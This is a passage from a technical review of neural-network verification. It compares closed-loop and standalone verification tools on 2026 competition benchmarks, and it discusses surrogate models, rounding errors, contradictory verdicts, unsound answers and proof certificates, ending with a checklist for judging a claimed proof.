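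Similar commands are better evidence than similar images, because the plant responds only to the command. In Geng and colleagues' braking system, the average command error was 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the strongest brake setting, that changes the deceleration by about 0.25 metres per second squared. If the error were always in the same direction, the car would be half a metre out of place after two seconds, which is a lot when it must stop within 3.5 metres of the obstacle. Unlike an average, a proven limit on the command error would solve the problem, because the verifier could add it to the command as a disturbance.

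According to Mitra and colleagues, Sydney Katz and colleagues measured how well their generator's images cover the plausible ones. Ma and colleagues instead assume that for every state and every condition, some latent value gives an image within a distance ε of the real one. Under this assumption, if the verifier enlarges the set of generated images by ε and proves the surrogate loop safe, the real loop is safe too. The theorem is useful because it states exactly what must be true of the generator. However, no finite sample of images can establish the assumption, and Ma and colleagues report no value of ε for their generators. A large ε would also widen the range of all 128 pixels at every step.

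Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in learned world models also occur in real systems. This supports using surrogates to find faults, because engineers can replay each suspected failure with the real camera. The evidence does not show that a system with no failures in the surrogate has none in reality.

A perception contract has the same gap but requires less, since it compares a few estimated numbers with the true state instead of matching whole images. Geng and colleagues propose, as future work, statistically bounding the difference between the surrogate and real loops. For instance, one could calibrate a limit on the command error over complete runs with the real camera, as for perception contracts, and then prove the surrogate loop safe for all errors up to that limit.

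## Judging a result: size, cost and soundness

The proofs that included a camera surrogate took up to a thousand GPU-hours for 32 × 32-pixel images. The 2026 closed-loop competition leaves out the camera, so it shows more clearly how large a controller and plant the tools can handle. Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on the same 64-core server and 12 problems. No controller had more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs.

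These figures describe the problems the organisers chose, and the tools may also be able to handle larger controllers. The number of neurons did not predict difficulty well. Three tools each took 7 to 11 seconds on a steering controller with 500 neurons, while on a drone controller with 192 neurons one tool took almost an hour and another failed.

### The hardest closed loops

In this table, "pieces" are the parts into which a tool divided the starting set.

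| Problem | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Verified, 33 s | Verified, 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Unknown | No result | Unknown |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | Verified for a smaller starting set, 227 s | Unknown | No result |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | Verified, 412 s | Verified, 135 s, 640 pieces | Not verified |
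| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | Verified, 2.3 s | Verified, 22 s, 25 pieces | Verified, 7.6 s |

The quadrotor is a drone whose three position and three velocity variables each start between −0.4 and 0.4. Its altitude must settle between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. JuliaReach could prove this only for starting values between −0.004 and 0.004, a range a hundred times narrower in each of the six variables. The proof therefore covers a trillionth of the original starting set's volume.

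No tool has solved the docking problem, although its plant is linear. The spacecraft's speed must never exceed 0.2 + 0.002054·r metres per second, where r is its distance from the target in metres. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement. The thin margin at the start probably contributes too. At the nearest starting point, 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403, and the fastest starting speed is 0.396. When JuliaReach's developers halved the range of starting velocities, that margin grew from 0.007 to about 0.2, and JuliaReach proved the requirement in seven seconds. The form of the requirement cannot explain CORA's difficulty, because the set it computed grew out of control.

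CartPole needs ten times as many control steps as the quadrotor. After eight seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. CORA proved this after its developers shrank the starting range of each variable to 40% of its original width, leaving 2.6% of the original volume. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" for a problem listed as "balancing", which is presumably CartPole.

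### Comparing ReLU with sigmoid and tanh

TORA, the cart steadied by a rotating mass, comes with three controllers. All the verdicts below are "verified".

| Tool | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 9.0 s | 4.7 s | 2.4 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.9 s, 12 pieces | 7.1 s | 5.9 s |
| JuliaReach | 65.6 s, 240 pieces | 0.15 s | 0.12 s |
| immrax | No result | 0.04 s | 0.04 s |

These results don't show that ReLU is harder to verify, because the problems differ. The ReLU controller has to keep the state inside a box for 20 seconds, while the other two have to bring it to a target within five. The starting set for ReLU also has about 400 times the volume. The labels are uncertain too, because the problem description gives both of the other controllers sigmoid hidden layers and a tanh output, while the results call one of them "ReLU/tanh". The order also depends on the tool, since CROWN-Reach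 verified the ReLU controller faster than the other two.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

The two navigation controllers steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. Both have two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs and a tanh output. The developers trained the standard controller on individual states. For the robust one, they represented each uncertain state as a set and adjusted the weights using the whole set. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one, and CROWN-Reach verified it six times faster. immrax, which assumes continuous feedback, reported a proof only for the robust controller. Sasaki and colleagues do not compare how efficiently the two controllers reach the goal, so these results do not show whether robust training made the controller less efficient.

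For image classifiers, there are measurements of this price. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to be provably robust on small colour photographs, with α,β-CROWN allowed 1,000 seconds per image:

| Network and largest pixel change | Correct | Correct and provably robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven layers, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Same design but wider, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
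| Seven layers, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The wider network is more accurate but has fewer provably robust images. Training against larger changes leaves few cases undecided but makes the network considerably less accurate.

Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network to make some stable neurons unstable without changing its outputs. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 cases in a benchmark built this way, while PyRAT solved 94.

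### Networks on their own

The competition for networks without a plant had 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 cases, 3,373 of them in the main track. Each case consisted of a network, a requirement and a time limit. The largest network, VGG16, has 138 million parameters, about 2,000 times as many as the docking controller.

| Tool | Proved | Falsified | Share solved | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
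| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |

A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool scores 100. With 24 benchmarks in the main track, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400, Vibecheck 2,279, PyRAT 1,814 and NeuralSAT 1,726. The first three also led the smaller second track in the same order.

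The share of cases solved can be misleading. Almost a third of the main track's cases come from one benchmark, which classifies sentences with a network of about 4,000 parameters. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, still solved nearly half of the cases.

Results for large networks often cover tiny sets of inputs. In one benchmark, networks with up to 7.4 million parameters recognise objects in a room while the camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 cases, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, far smaller than the shaking of a camera on a moving robot.

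### Why closed loops lag behind

A proof about a network alone has to bound the network's output only once, but the quadrotor proof bounds its controller's output 50 times, and the errors accumulate. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this repeated interaction between controller and system makes CartPole hard to verify.

A classifier can also tolerate loose bounds, because its answer stays the same as long as the right class has the highest score. Splitting is less effective in a control loop because the tool has to carry each piece through all the remaining steps, whereas a network verifier can discard a branch once it is settled. Part of that work also runs on slower hardware. For example, CROWN-Reach bounds the network on a GPU but computes the plant's Taylor models on a CPU.

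Less work has also gone into the closed-loop tools. Four took part in 2026, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list five for 2025. The verdicts hardly changed between the two years. The largest speedups came from rewriting JuliaReach's software libraries, which cut one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14, so running time depends partly on code quality.

The gap narrows when a closed-loop question becomes a condition on a single step, as with barrier functions. One benchmark for network verifiers combines the plant, the controller and a safety certificate into a single network with two to six inputs. Three tools settled all 12 cases, half of them by finding a counterexample. Another benchmark tests a Lyapunov function for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 cases, and no other tool proved any. The proofs apply to a small ReLU network that approximates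 the drone's equations of motion, rather than to the equations themselves.

### Checking that two results concern the same problem

A "verified" and a "falsified" verdict can both be right if the control timing differs, as with the single pendulum. immrax's result for attitude control, which concerns the orientation of a rotating body, is harder to interpret. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the body avoids an unsafe set for three seconds under sample-and-hold. immrax's result is listed as "falsified" in the results table but described as verified in the accompanying text. The closing discussion is consistent with the table, since it lists attitude control as a case where continuous feedback can change the outcome. The problem description is also confusing, because it gives the aim as showing that the requirement does not hold. The code is public, so a new run could resolve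 the discrepancy. Until then, immrax's verdict is best left out of any comparison.

A discrete-time result may concern a different plant as well. The competition's discrete-time versions use Euler's method, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step:

x(k + 1) = x(k) + f(x(k))·Δt.

For dx/dt = −x and a step of 0.1 seconds, the forward Euler method multiplies the state by 0.9, while the true factor is e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. A proof about the continuous plant has to bound this difference.

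The starting set is the easiest condition to overlook. In CORA's results table, only an asterisk after "CartPole" shows that the starting set was reduced. JuliaReach's quadrotor entry is "unknown", although its developers proved the requirement for a much smaller starting set. The same proof could have been reported as verifying a 12-variable drone.

### Rounding errors

Many proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it can represent only even whole numbers. Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to its input x and then subtracts the same number. The output is x in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic an input of 0.75 gives 0 because the sum rounds to 16,777,216. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic could therefore show that the output is at least 0.5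 whenever x is at least 0.5, even though the running program violates this property.

Training is unlikely to produce such extreme weights, but smaller errors matter when a requirement holds only narrowly. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs that expose such errors. They found images that a verifier had certified as robust but that the network misclassified after a permitted change. They also constructed networks for which another verifier gave wrong results.

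Rounding can affect both the verifier and the network it analyses. A verifier can protect its calculations by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. Because of rounding, the network's outputs depend on the hardware and the order of additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then adding 1 again gives 16,777,216, but adding the two 1s first gives 16,777,218. To cover the deployed network, a proof has to either allow for the rounding error in every layer or show that the requirement holds by a margin larger than the total error.

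Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real arithmetic. PyRAT's developers claim that it accounts for floating-point errors, but only when it runs on a CPU. α,β-CROWN can run with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and the higher precision makes rounding errors smaller but does not bound them.

### Counterexamples and wrong answers

Checking a counterexample is simple in principle, because anyone can run the network on it. But earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance in the constraints. One tool could prove the exact requirement while another returned a counterexample that violated only the loosened version, and both could count as correct.

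In 2026 the input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers ran it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. If the output violated the requirement without any tolerance, they accepted the counterexample over any claimed proof. If the output violated it only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool that found the counterexample still received full points, but tools that claimed a proof were not penalised.

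Two tools can therefore both earn points for contradictory answers, and this seems to have happened in a new cruise-control benchmark. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 cases, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. So in at least one case α,β-CROWN reported a proof where Vibecheck reported a counterexample, yet neither received a penalty. The tolerance rule probably explains this. An engineer should treat such a case as having no safety margin.

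The main track produced 1,135 penalties, but most do not indicate false proofs. Tools are also penalized for missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate received 955 of the penalties, and its developer reports a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on the sentence benchmark, where they outweighed 963 correct answers and reduced its score to zero. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, where it solved 59 of the 60 cases but scored lower than Vibecheck, which solved 53 without an error.

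A false proof can also go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the images on which an attack succeeded, so other tools were unlikely to find a counterexample to ACT's results. Those results may be right, but they need independent confirmation because ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

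Some "verified" answers are not backed by proofs. SobolBox samples a network and searches for its extreme outputs, then answers "verified" if the range it found contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", yet SobolBox received credit for 204 of them in the main track. NNV and n2v also include a method based on conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

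Benchmarks with known answers are a better test of soundness. One encodes 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, as ReLU networks. CORA gave one wrong answer and SuperSimple gave 14. A good record on such tests is reassuring, but it cannot prove that a tool's code is free of errors. Vibecheck had no penalties in either track, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

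### Certificates that another program can check

A proof certificate lets people check a result without trusting the tool that produced it. The earlier proof split one neuron to show that the vehicle's network satisfies y − 2x ≤ 0.6 for offsets x between −0.5 and 1. Its certificate would record the split and the inequalities to add in each half. A violation would mean that a − b − 2x > 0.6, where a = ReLU(2x) and b = ReLU(−x).

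- If x ≥ 0, then a = 2x, which leaves −b > 0.6. Adding b ≥ 0 gives 0 > 0.6.
- If x ≤ 0, then a = 0, which leaves −b − 2x > 0.6. Adding b + x ≥ 0 and x + 0.5 ≥ 0 gives 0.5 > 0.6.

Both results are false, so no violation exists. A checking program only has to confirm that the two cases cover every offset, each inequality holds, and the sums are correct. It can be much simpler than a verifier, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

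Larger proofs require multiplying the inequalities by suitable numbers before adding them. Such numbers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution, by Farkas' lemma. The certificate needs an entry for every branch that the verifier closed, so it can become very long. For sigmoid layers, the checker must also confirm that each bounding line or polynomial stays on the correct side of the curve. A closed-loop certificate would also have to justify every segment of the flowpipe.

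Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for their competition. The 2026 rules accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

### A checklist for a claimed proof

1. **Model:** Find out what replaces the camera, the sensors and the plant, and what evidence links each replacement to the real component.
2. **Requirement:** Read the exact condition and how long it must hold. Check whether the proof covers the time between samples.
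3. **Starting set:** Compare the range of every variable with the original problem, and multiply the ratios to see how much of the volume remains.
4. **Timing:** Confirm the control period and whether the controller holds its output constant. For a discrete-time model, look for a bound on the integration error.
5. **Network:** Check that the weights, the activations and any scaling of inputs and outputs match the deployed version.
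6. **Cost:** Note the hardware, the number of pieces and any tuning for the particular problem. Ask how the number of pieces would grow with another uncertain variable.
7. **Undecided cases:** Count "unknown" results and timeouts separately from proofs and counterexamples.
8. **Arithmetic:** Establish whether the proof accounts for rounding in both the verifier and the deployed network. If it does not, compare the margin with the likely error.
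9. **Counterexamples:** Replay each one in the original system, with the exact input limits and the real control timing.
10. **Independent check:** Look for a certificate that a separate program has checked. Failing that, run a second tool based on a different method, since tools that share a library can share its bugs.
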